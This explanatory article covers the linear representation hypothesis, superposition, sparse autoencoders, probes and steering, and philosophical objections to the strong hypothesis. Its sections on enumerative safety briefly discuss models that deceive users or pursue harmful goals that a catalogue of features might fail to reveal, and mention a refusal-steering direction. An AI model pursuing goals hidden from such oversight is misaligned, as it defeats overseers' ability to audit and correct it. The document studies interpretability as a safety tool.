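# The strong linear representation hypothesis and whether sparse dictionary features can fully explain neural networks

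## Activations, directions and sparse dictionaries

A trained neural network turns its input, such as a piece of text, into long lists of numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a property of the input ("this text is French") corresponds to one direction in the space of those lists. The weak version of the hypothesis covers some or many of the properties a network uses, and the strong version covers all or nearly all of them. The hypothesis matters most to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, because many of the field's tools rely on some form of it. If the strong version held, a large enough catalogue of directions might describe everything inside a network.

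In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They trace the rise to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small neural networks by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned in training, and usually passes the results through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, and each entry belongs to one neuron. An activation with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, much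 as a pair of numbers is a point on a map.

*Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, contrasts the local view, in which each neuron stands for one thing, with the distributed view, in which many neurons together encode each concept. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defended the distributed view in the 1980s. Some neurons fit the local view, but many do not. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

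Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector called its embedding, and runs these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking a linear projection of a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding its output back in. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

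Layers read from and write to the residual stream only through matrices, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, so anyone looking for features there has to look for directions. Many neurons also share the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP layers so far typically contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

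### Reading and writing a direction

To *read* a direction from an activation is to take their dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. When the direction has length one, this measures how far the activation extends along it. For example, the reading of the activation (3, 1) along the length-one direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. To *write* a direction is to add a multiple of it to the activation. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading by 2, to 4.6. Writing along one direction does not change the reading along any direction at right angles to it, so the reading along (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −1.8.

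An MLP neuron reads the direction that its input weights define, adds a constant called a bias, applies the ReLU, and writes another direction scaled by the result. Işık's lecture slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* give the example of the name Michael Jordan. One neuron responds to "Michael", another to "Jordan" and another to the full name, and together they add a direction for "plays basketball" to the vector.

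A linear representation can be defined with these operations. Suppose a network represents several features, meaning properties or variables such as "mentions a dog". The representation is linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Working out whether raw text mentions a dog is non-linear and may take many layers. It is harder to define a feature, and Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in the 2022 paper without committing firmly to any.

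### The word-vector result

The best-known evidence for directions with a meaning predates transformers. A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the vectors that a language model had learned in its input layer and found that pairs of words with the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, the difference *woman* − *man* acts as a gender direction, and adding it to the vector for *king* gives a vector very close to the one for *queen*.

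*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced a widely used set of word vectors, which scored 75% on analogy questions of the same form, according to Lee and colleagues. GloVe vectors do much worse on a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which was introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016). BATS has 99,200 questions, divided equally among 40 relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka trained GloVe vectors on about five billion words, and these scored 80.4% on the older Google test but 28.5% on BATS. Both scores come from the same vectors, so the drop is due to the questions.

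The older test relied heavily on a few easy relations, and pairs of capitals and countries made up more than half of its semantic questions. On BATS, a second set of vectors that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts scored 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals, and 0% on animals and their shelters, such as fox and den. The vectors scored 25% on male–female pairs such as actor and actress, the relation behind the famous example. The scoring is also lenient because it removes the three words in the question from the possible answers.

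Still, 28.5% is far above chance with a vocabulary of about 300,000 words, so the offsets do capture some relations. For the rest, Gladkova and colleagues leave open whether the vectors lack the information or adding an offset is the wrong way to extract it, an ambiguity that arises whenever a linear method fails.

### Superposition: three directions in a plane

A space with *d* dimensions has at most *d* directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly represents many more properties than that. Under the proposed explanation, called superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, which researchers call interference. A later section covers how many features can fit, but a case small enough to work out by hand shows the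 mechanism.

Three features can share a plane, with their directions 120° apart: "French" along (1, 0), "dog" along (−0.5, 0.87) and "law" along (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5. A text that activates only "French", with strength 0.8, gives the activation (0.8, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.8 for French, −0.4 for dog and −0.4 for law. The two negative values are interference. Feature strengths in this example are never negative, so a ReLU can set those values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 0.8, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

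| Active features | Readings (French, dog, law) | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| French 0.8 | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| French 1, dog 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French 1, dog 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| French 1, dog 1, law 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, they distort each other's readings. French and dog at strength 1 each read as only 0.5, because each lowers the other's reading by half its own strength. If French stays at 1 but dog is only 0.4, dog reads as 0, and the output is identical to that of a text with French at 0.8 and no dog. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can tell these two inputs apart, because the activation no longer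 contains the information that distinguishes them.

This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. If each of the three features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs. If each is active half of the time, this happens on 50% of inputs. Dropping one feature would give the other two a dimension each, but would lose the dropped feature every time it occurs. The triangle is better than this only when the features are rare.

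The triangle is a favourable case because all its interference is negative. When five directions are spread evenly around a plane, neighbours overlap by about +0.31, so one active feature produces false positive readings for the features on either side. A negative bias before the ReLU removes these small readings, but it also subtracts the same amount from the true reading. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for the 2022 paper compensated with somewhat longer feature vectors.

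### How a sparse autoencoder works

The three directions in the example above were given, but nobody knows a trained network's directions in advance. With superposition, they can't be found by looking at individual neurons either. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to find them. It learns a dictionary of directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms rebuilds any given activation. Rebuilding activations this way doesn't show that each atom stands for a feature the network uses.

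The version that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoder and a decoder. Write *x* for the activation, *b* for a learned offset that the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end, and *m* for the number of atoms. The encoder computes a strength *f*ᵢ for each atom:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU( *e*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ )

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads for atom *i*, and *c*ᵢ is a bias that sets the cut-off. The decoder then writes the atoms *d*ᵢ, each of length one, in proportion to their strengths:

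*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Training adjusts all of these quantities so as to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ( *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ )

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, the strengths would be arbitrary. In the triangle, the three directions add up to zero, so strengths of (0.8, 0, 0), (1.8, 1, 1) and (2.8, 2, 2) all rebuild the same activation perfectly. Their penalties are 0.8λ, 3.8λ and 6.8λ, and the smallest belongs to the first, in which only French is active.

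The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate strengths, even when its dictionary is perfect. If an atom's true strength is 0.8, the loss is smallest at a strength of 0.8 − λ/2. A larger λ leaves fewer atoms active and makes the copy less accurate. The difference between the activation and its copy is the reconstruction error.

The width of a dictionary, *m*, is the total number of atoms available. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 atoms most closely. The number of active atoms is how many have a strength above zero on a given input, usually reported as an average. If 20 of the 4,096 atoms are active for a particular word, for example, a person who wants to understand that activation can look at 20 atoms and their strengths instead of 512 entangled numbers.

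The encoder is deliberately simple. It takes dot products with the activation and applies a cut-off, which limits how accurately it can find feature strengths. Suppose it reads along the atoms themselves, and French and dog are both present at strength 1. It finds a strength of 0.5 for each, so the decoder rebuilds only half of the activation, although both correct atoms are in the dictionary. More elaborate search methods would do better, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot read. An MLP layer also uses dot products and a cut-off, so the autoencoder should be roughly as powerful as the layers it imitates.

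The loss does not measure whether an atom is meaningful or how the network later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues therefore set further criteria for a useful dictionary. A person should be able to describe which inputs make an atom active and how changing its strength affects later layers, and the atoms together should account for a significant portion of what the layer does. A full explanation would require them to account for all of it.

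### Probes and steering

Linear probes and steering can use directions without a dictionary. A linear probe is a direction, usually with a bias, that a researcher fits to labelled examples so that reading it from the activation predicts a property chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is French. Steering means writing a chosen direction into the activation while the network runs, to see how the output changes. That direction can come from a probe, from the difference between two sets of activations, or from a dictionary. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which researchers at Anthropic found an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers increased the atom's strength, the model's answers turned towards the bridge.

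## What the strong and weak versions claim

Elhage and colleagues (2022) split the linear representation hypothesis into two properties. Activations are decomposable if they break down into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the other features, so that "French" means the same thing whether or not "dog" is active. They are linear if each of those features also has its own direction. Decomposability lets researchers study one part of a network without keeping the rest in mind, and linearity lets them limit their search for those parts to directions. Elhage and colleagues expected both properties to be widespread.

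Elhage and colleagues thought linear features were likely, partly because of how layers compute. A neuron's output is larger the more closely its input matches its weights, so the output already behaves like a feature with a strength. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, whereas a feature in another format would take more than one layer to read. They agreed that a network with several layers can store and retrieve information non-linearly, but thought this would usually be inefficient.

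The hypothesis also depends on what counts as a feature, and they considered three answers:

- **Any function of the input.** On this definition "cat" and "car" are features, but so are the mixtures "cat + car" and "cat − car", which don't look like units that a network would reuse.
- **Any property that people understand.** This excludes whatever a network discovers before people do, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding program AlphaFold might rely on.
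- **Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with this definition in mind, while admitting that it is slightly circular.

The circularity affects the hypothesis itself. A neuron is a direction, so if a feature is whatever gets its own neuron in a large enough network, every feature is a direction in that larger network by definition. This definition leaves open whether the smaller network that people actually trained also represents each feature as a direction. Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear depends on how features are defined.

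### Weak, strong and monosemantic

The 2022 definition does not specify how many features are directions. Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with distinguishing in 2024 between the weak version, that some or many features are directions, and the strong version, that all or the vast majority are.

Evidence for the weak hypothesis is not evidence for the strong one. Finding directions for a thousand features shows only that those thousand are represented as directions. Researchers usually find them with probes or dictionaries that can return only directions, so even a longer search with these methods would miss features in other formats.

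Much work on sparse autoencoders relies on a further claim, the monosemanticity assumption, under which each atom has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Researchers take it for granted when they judge an atom by collecting the texts on which it is most active and asking what the texts have in common. It is independent of both versions, because they concern the format in which a network stores its variables, and monosemanticity concerns whether a person can make sense of them. That gives four combinations, which differ in what a complete catalogue of a network's atoms would contain:

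| | Every atom has one meaning a person can understand in isolation | Some atoms do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong hypothesis true** | All features are in the catalogue, and a person can understand every entry | All features are in the catalogue, but some entries make no sense by themselves |
| **Only the weak hypothesis true** | A person can understand every entry, but features in other formats are missing | Features are missing, and some entries make no sense by themselves |

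For an example of the top right cell, suppose a network uses one direction to count the steps of an internal procedure. The count is a feature with its own atom, and later layers depend on it. However, the texts on which the atom is active may share no visible property, and only someone who already understood the procedure could say what the atom was for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, allows for such cases because it defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and does not require it to have a natural human description.

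In the bottom left cell, every atom might be as clear as "Arabic text", while the network stores another variable along a curve and no single atom represents that variable. Someone reading through the atoms would find nothing wrong with any of them and would have no way to notice the gap.

Only the top left cell supports the conclusion that a large enough catalogue of features describes the whole model in terms a person can understand. Even there, the catalogue has to include the intermediate variables of the computation as well as properties of the input. Otherwise it would leave out what the network does with the properties it detects.

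### Enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive its users, but they saw no established way to show this. Their most promising idea was to identify every feature in the model, which would allow claims of the form "no feature in this model does X" and might expose problems that nobody had thought to test for. This plan to list and check every feature is known as enumerative safety. Bau presents enumeration as the goal that explains the rest of the 2022 paper.

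If a network had no superposition and its features lined up with its neurons, listing the features would mean listing the neurons. With superposition, researchers first have to find the directions that represent the features. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that can enumerate all features a "solution to superposition". One of the methods they proposed was dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders.

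The plan depends on the top left cell of the table. If a network stores some features as something other than directions, the catalogue will miss them, and one of them could be harmful. If some entries make no sense in isolation, the person checking them can't establish that they are harmless. The difference between "all" and "the vast majority" also matters. If a model had a million features and 99% of them were directions, the catalogue would still miss 10,000. That would be an excellent result for most scientific purposes, but it wouldn't support a claim that the model lacks a particular feature.

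Under the weak hypothesis, a catalogue of features could still reveal a worrying one but could not rule one out. Behavioural tests have the same limitation. Barez and colleagues note that such tests can confirm that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Much of the appeal of listing every feature was that it could overcome this limitation.

Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that a model that represents the world will need to represent deception, because deception occurs in the world, so the absence of a deception feature is not quite the right thing to look for. They hoped to claim instead that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, the parts of the network's computation that produce particular behaviours. This requires knowing how features interact as well as which ones exist. The claim also has to hold for all the inputs a model might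 meet, including unfamiliar ones, so they did not think a set of directions that works on one narrow kind of text was enough.

Smith was unsure how many researchers held the strong hypothesis outright, but he thought that plans like this one presuppose it. Estimates of how many features a model has can rest on the same assumption. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, considered how much a dictionary with 13 million features had missed. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the model, Claude, could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggested that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. This estimate assumes that each piece of knowledge has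 its own feature, and the weak hypothesis gives no reason to think so.

### One-dimensional features and linear features

In the same notes, Olah revised the definition. Other researchers had found features that language models arrange in a circle, and he concluded that the 2022 wording had run together two claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, each with a single direction. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two things:

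- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** when a feature becomes stronger, its vector becomes longer and keeps its direction.

A network can combine features by addition and represent intensity by scaling even if some features are not one-dimensional. Suppose a network represents the wind in two dimensions, with the compass bearing as the angle of a vector and the wind's strength as its length. If east is (1, 0) and north is (0, 1), a north-east wind is (1.41, 1.41) at strength 2 and (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1. No single direction represents the wind, so the one-dimensional claim is false for this network. But halving the wind's strength still halves the vector. If a third dimension represents "French", a French text about the stronger wind, with "French" at strength 0.8, gives (1.41,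 1.41, 0.8), which is the sum of the wind and "French" vectors.

Olah kept the mathematical claim that features add and scale. He argued that if some features turn out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if features do not add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights. He also argued that the existing evidence mostly concerns the mathematical claim. For example, a probe for "north-east wind" tests for one bearing chosen in advance, which is a single direction, so the probe works whether or not the wind feature as a whole is one-dimensional. Steering toward a chosen bearing works for the same reason.

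The revision still limits the shapes a feature can take. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which a feature varies continuously, such as a circle representing compass bearings. Intensity as scaling requires every point on the manifold to define a ray, along which the activation shrinks towards a common zero point as the feature weakens. Because length represents intensity, a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. Addition works if the manifold is orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal, to the other features.

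Olah considered adding a third criterion, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. He was unsure how to state it formally and whether it belonged in the definition at all. The criterion is harder to meet for manifolds, such as a circle representing compass bearings. Two bearings 5° apart have a dot product of about 0.996, so a linear readout along one picks up almost all of the other. A network that needs to tell them apart may have to bend the circle through additional dimensions.

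The revision makes it harder to catalogue a network's features. Olah described a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional ones, with no direction more basic than the others. A list of atoms could include some of these directions but never all of them, so a full catalogue would have to include curves and surfaces as well as directions. The revision also makes it harder to tell when several directions belong to one feature. Olah suggested continuity as a sign. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours treating the days as a single feature over seven that tend to occur together.

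### Three senses of a linear direction

Researchers also disagree about what a direction has to do in order to count. Lee and colleagues summarise three senses that Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch distinguished in 2024, all of which start from pairs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen":

- **Subspace:** the differences between the members of each pair all lie along a shared direction, as in the word-vector result.
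- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the value of the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a multiple of the direction changes the concept in the model's output.

A language model has a vector for each possible next word, called the word's unembedding. It scores each word by taking the dot product of the final-layer activation with that vector, and makes the word's probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Let *v* be the unembedding of "queen" minus the unembedding of "king". The reading of the activation along *v*, which is their dot product, is then the score of "queen" minus the score of "king". This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "queen" to the probability of "king".

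Suppose the reading for "He is the" is −2, which makes "queen" e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as likely as "king". Adding α*v* to the activation raises the reading by α|*v*|². If |*v*|² is 4 and α is 1, the reading becomes 2, and "queen" becomes about 7.4 times as likely as "king". So *v*, which comes from the difference between the two words, can be used both to measure their relative probability and to change it.

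Adding *v* might also change other things, such as the language of the output. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Changing male to female is separable from changing English to French, but changing English to French is not separable from changing English to Russian. Ideally, separable concepts would have directions at right angles. But angles in activation space have no fixed meaning, because stretching the space changes them yet makes no difference to the model if the next weights undo the stretch.

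Park and colleagues therefore measured angles with what they call the causal inner product. Bau explains it as a dot product corrected for how the unembedding vectors vary together, chosen so that separable concepts are at right angles. It makes the three senses versions of one idea. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions behind the proofs. Lee and colleagues add that later researchers also found right angles between random concepts, because almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A right angle is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separable.

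The theory also covers only the last layer, where a dot product directly determines the output. In experiments, probes tend to be most accurate and steering most effective in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Until someone explains it, a theorem about the last layer doesn't justify a method that works in the middle layers. Another gap is concepts without an opposite. "Golden Gate Bridge" has no natural counterpart in the way that "king" has "queen", but researchers still found an atom for the bridge and steered a model with it.

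### A definition for one feature at a time

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with a claim about one feature in one setting. To state it, a researcher has to fix a model, a layer, a distribution of inputs and a feature. Specifying the feature means giving its value *y*(*x*) for each input *x*, a loss that scores predictions of that value, and a tolerance ε for the average loss. Write *h*(*x*) for the activation. The definition has two parts:

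- **Formation:** the layer represents the feature linearly if some matrix *W* and offset *b* exist such that predicting *y*(*x*) by *W h*(*x*) + *b* gives an average loss of at most ε.
- **Use:** the model uses this representation if a specified intervention on *h*(*x*) changes the output in the way that a corresponding change in the feature should.

Probes provide evidence about formation. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is one minus the probe's accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy. Probes can't show use, because a property may be readable from an activation even if later layers never read it from there. Evidence about use has to come from changing the activation.

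An intervention can succeed at one setting of the definition even if the network also represents the same concept non-linearly. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to decline a request, but other structures may also affect refusal, and the model may encode it across several layers and in other shapes.

Whether a feature meets the formation condition depends heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. If its value is defined as the activation's projection onto a random direction *u*, a linear function predicts that value perfectly, and the layer represents the feature linearly by construction. The broadest of the 2022 definitions allows this choice because the projection is a function of the input. A formation result is informative only if the researcher defines the feature's value without reference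 to the activation, for example by a human label or a rule about the text.

### What would refute each version

The versions differ in how exposed they are to evidence. For most of them, a change in what counts as a feature can turn an apparent refutation into a success:

| Claim | Result that would refute it | How redefining "feature" can rescue it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: some or many features are single directions | A broad search that finds directions for hardly any features | Say that the failures were not among the "some" |
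| Strong, for all features | One feature that the network uses in another format | Redescribe it as several directions, or deny that the network uses it |
| Strong, for the vast majority | A count in which many features have another format | Count one curved feature as many straight ones |
| Monosemanticity | An atom that the network uses but that makes sense only within a larger procedure | Treat the atom as a mixture that a larger dictionary would split |
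| Olah's mathematical linearity | Features that do not add, or whose meaning changes with length | Treat each combination, or each length, as a new feature |
| Lee and colleagues' formation and use | A loss above ε for every linear map, or an intervention without the expected effect | Change the specification, which makes it a different claim |

Lee and colleagues regard the weak hypothesis as the hardest to handle. It claims only that some features are represented linearly, so no counterexample can refute it. Confirming one case gives little support for the next, because studies that appear to examine the same feature often examine different ones. One experiment on gender turned "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question, and ...". New models also keep replacing old ones, and a result about one model may not hold for its successor.

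Some researchers test linearity statistically. Lee and colleagues describe a test in which word vectors for people fitted a linear pattern of attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they did when the attributes were randomly shuffled. This rules out a complete lack of linear structure, but it does not show that the structure is wholly linear, since a partly curved arrangement would also fit better than a random one.

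The "all" form of the strong hypothesis is much easier to refute, and Lee and colleagues cite several apparent counterexamples. The best known are circular features, which count against the claim that every feature is a single direction but not against Olah's revised claim. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, may be a problem for both claims. Some of them represent a token's position by distance from the centre of a set of concentric shells, which conflicts with the rule that length represents intensity. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

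When a feature appears to be represented non-linearly, redefining it is sometimes the right response. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg fitted linear probes to a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. They report that the probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, which looked like evidence for a non-linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes had to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's.

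If it is known whose turn it is, a disc's colour determines its owner, and its owner determines its colour. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. No weighted sum of ownership and turn with a cut-off can compute this, so a linear probe can fail on colour even when ownership and turn are both linear features. With a tolerance of 0.05, ownership meets the formation condition but colour does not.

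If the network uses colour as a feature, the failed colour probe suggests that it represents colour non-linearly, and the strong hypothesis fails. If the network uses only ownership, colour is a quantity that people find natural, and the failed probe has no bearing on the hypothesis. Defending the hypothesis by replacing colour with ownership is reasonable here because it predicted that probes for ownership would succeed, and that prediction could have failed. The defence would not have been reasonable if the only argument for ownership had been that colour did not work.

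Lee and colleagues' definition makes such moves visible, because changing the feature changes the claim. But it also limits each result to a single model, layer, feature and set of inputs. No collection of these results amounts to the strong hypothesis without an independent list of the features a network uses. A complete dictionary is supposed to provide that list, but the dictionaries in use build it from directions, so it is not independent of the hypothesis.

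Many papers nonetheless assume the general hypothesis. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use the term, and by far the largest group cites the hypothesis to justify a linear method, such as probing, steering or sparse autoencoders. If the hypothesis fails for a particular feature and layer, these researchers' observations still hold, but their reason for choosing a linear method is weaker, and a non-linear method might have found more.

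## Conceptual arguments about features, meaning and tacit knowledge

Some objections to the strong hypothesis don't depend on measurements. They concern whether everything a network can do has to correspond to a stored feature, and whether a dictionary would find the right features even if it did. Lewis Smith, who was then working on sparse autoencoders on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, collected many of these objections in a 2024 essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

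### Knowledge without a stored state

Smith's main objection comes from the philosophy of mind. In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), Daniel Dennett attacked the assumption that a system can act on a piece of knowledge only if some part of the system stands for it. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the kinds of representation that Dennett distinguished:

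- **Explicit:** something physically stored that the system can interpret and use, such as the sentence "Eeyore is a donkey" in a database.
- **Implicit:** whatever follows logically from the explicit items. A database that also contains "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.
- **Tacit:** knowledge built into the way the system works.

Dennett's example of tacit knowledge is a pocket calculator. When someone enters 2 + 2, it shows 4 because engineers arranged the circuits so that the signals for 2 and 2 produce the signal for 4. The question, the answer and some interim results are explicit, but the rules of arithmetic are not stored anywhere. Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that works from a lookup table. A user could not tell the two machines apart, but the table's entries would be explicit because the machine reads them.

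An atom that stands for a feature is an explicit representation. Smith argues that a network may not need one for everything it can do, and gives the example of how a knight moves in chess. A network could store the rule in some form and apply it, or it could have one weight for each pair of squares a knight's move apart, so that "knight on g1" raises the scores of e2, f3 and h3. An empty board has 336 such pairs, counting each direction separately. A network with these weights would follow the rule, and a dictionary might find atoms for the knight's position and for each candidate move, but would find none for the rule. The rule is also the same for every input, and a sparse autoencoder puts anything constant into its offset.

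Some knowledge has to be tacit, because otherwise explaining it leads to an infinite regress. Suppose we explain a chess move by saying that the player consults an internal picture of the board. Choosing a move on the internal board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so at some point a mechanism has to produce the move without consulting anything further. Reviewing his essay at the end of 2025, Smith gave this argument more weight than he had at first. He asked how a feature understands a concept, if a model understands the concept by activating that feature. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the strong hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

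The regress argument shows that some knowledge is tacit, but not how much of it is. Someone who believes the strong hypothesis can accept that a network's weights contain tacit knowledge and still hold that everything the weights act on is a direction.

Smith's second chess example is about a program's reasons for choosing a move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave better results after A. The network's estimates of individual positions may be explicit, but the reason for the choice is spread over the whole search, and perhaps no single state represents it.

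A much older chess program shows how a tendency can arise in this way. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Dennett's anecdote about a designer who said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Nothing in the program represented that aim. Cummins described several ways the tendency could arise. The program might evaluate moves by its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves score well, so the queen comes out early. Alternatively, the program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. The tendency would then depend on the opponents as much as on the program, and a full inventory of what the program represents would not include it.

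The same could be true of goals. Smith notes that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, though nothing inside them represents that goal. If a model pursued a harmful goal in this way, checking every entry in a catalogue of its features would not reveal it. The plan for enumerative safety assumes that this doesn't happen.

Cummins and Spitzer disagree about whether tacit knowledge is representation. Cummins argues that a program that merely executes a rule represents it only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents "if pulled, then stretch". Spitzer replies that a calculator's circuitry carries information about how to do arithmetic and has the function of doing so, which meets a standard philosophical definition of representation. On both accounts, though, there is no separate state for a dictionary to find.

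The tree-search example is the weakest part of Smith's case. AlphaZero's search calls the network many times, so the example shows that a system containing a network can have tacit reasons, not that the network alone can. No one has shown a literal tree search within a single forward pass (one run from input to output) of a language model, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find one. A model that writes out many steps of reasoning before it answers is a closer match to AlphaZero, although the text records some of those steps.

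The model's activations must also represent its decision. If a language model chooses between two moves, each written as a single token, one direction in the last activation gives the difference between their scores, as with "king" and "queen". Smith accepts that some such variable probably exists, but it represents the decision and not the reasons for it, and the decision is already visible in the output. Such a direction can still be useful, as the refusal direction is, because researchers can use it to change what the model does.

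How far the argument from tacit knowledge undermines the strong hypothesis depends on the definition of a feature. If features are the variables a network represents, a rule built into the weights is not a feature, and the strong hypothesis could be true of a network full of tacit knowledge. However, even if all features are directions, it does not follow that a list of directions describes the whole model.

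In the comments under his essay, Smith reads the hypothesis more broadly, as implying that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into operations on atoms. One commenter asked whether the MLP layers of a transformer were already counterexamples. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. He said the picture from the 2022 toy-model study holds only if everything an MLP does other than operate on atoms behaves like noise. That claim is about weights as much as activations, and a later section covers methods that decompose the weights directly.

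### What an atom is for

Even when a network stores a variable explicitly, the variable may have no meaning in terms of the input. One example is the step counter from the previous section, which Smith compares to the counting variable in a program's loop. Changing its value would make the procedure stop at the wrong step, yet the texts that most activate its atom could be as unrelated as recipes, contracts and football reports.

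A feature for "third item in a list" is different, because a reader can see the list in the text. Smith believes researchers have found such features. It is unknown whether transformers also contain true loop counters. He argues they could, unless a forward pass is limited to shallow computations, which would be a very strong claim.

The example rests on an idea Smith takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. He had seen a milder case in Pythia, a family of small language models, while studying how they track whether a noun is singular or plural across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". Several atoms appeared to carry the number of the noun, but the texts in the whole dataset that activated them most suggested something narrower. The texts where an atom is most active need not reveal how later layers use it on a particular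 kind of sentence, which is what the circuit shows.

A correct label can also leave most of the explanation missing. If an atom is active on Arabic text, saying that there is an Arabic feature does little to explain how the network recognises Arabic. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also be sensitive to grammar. Sensitivity to grammar would be much harder to explain, yet the feature's top examples could be the same in both cases.

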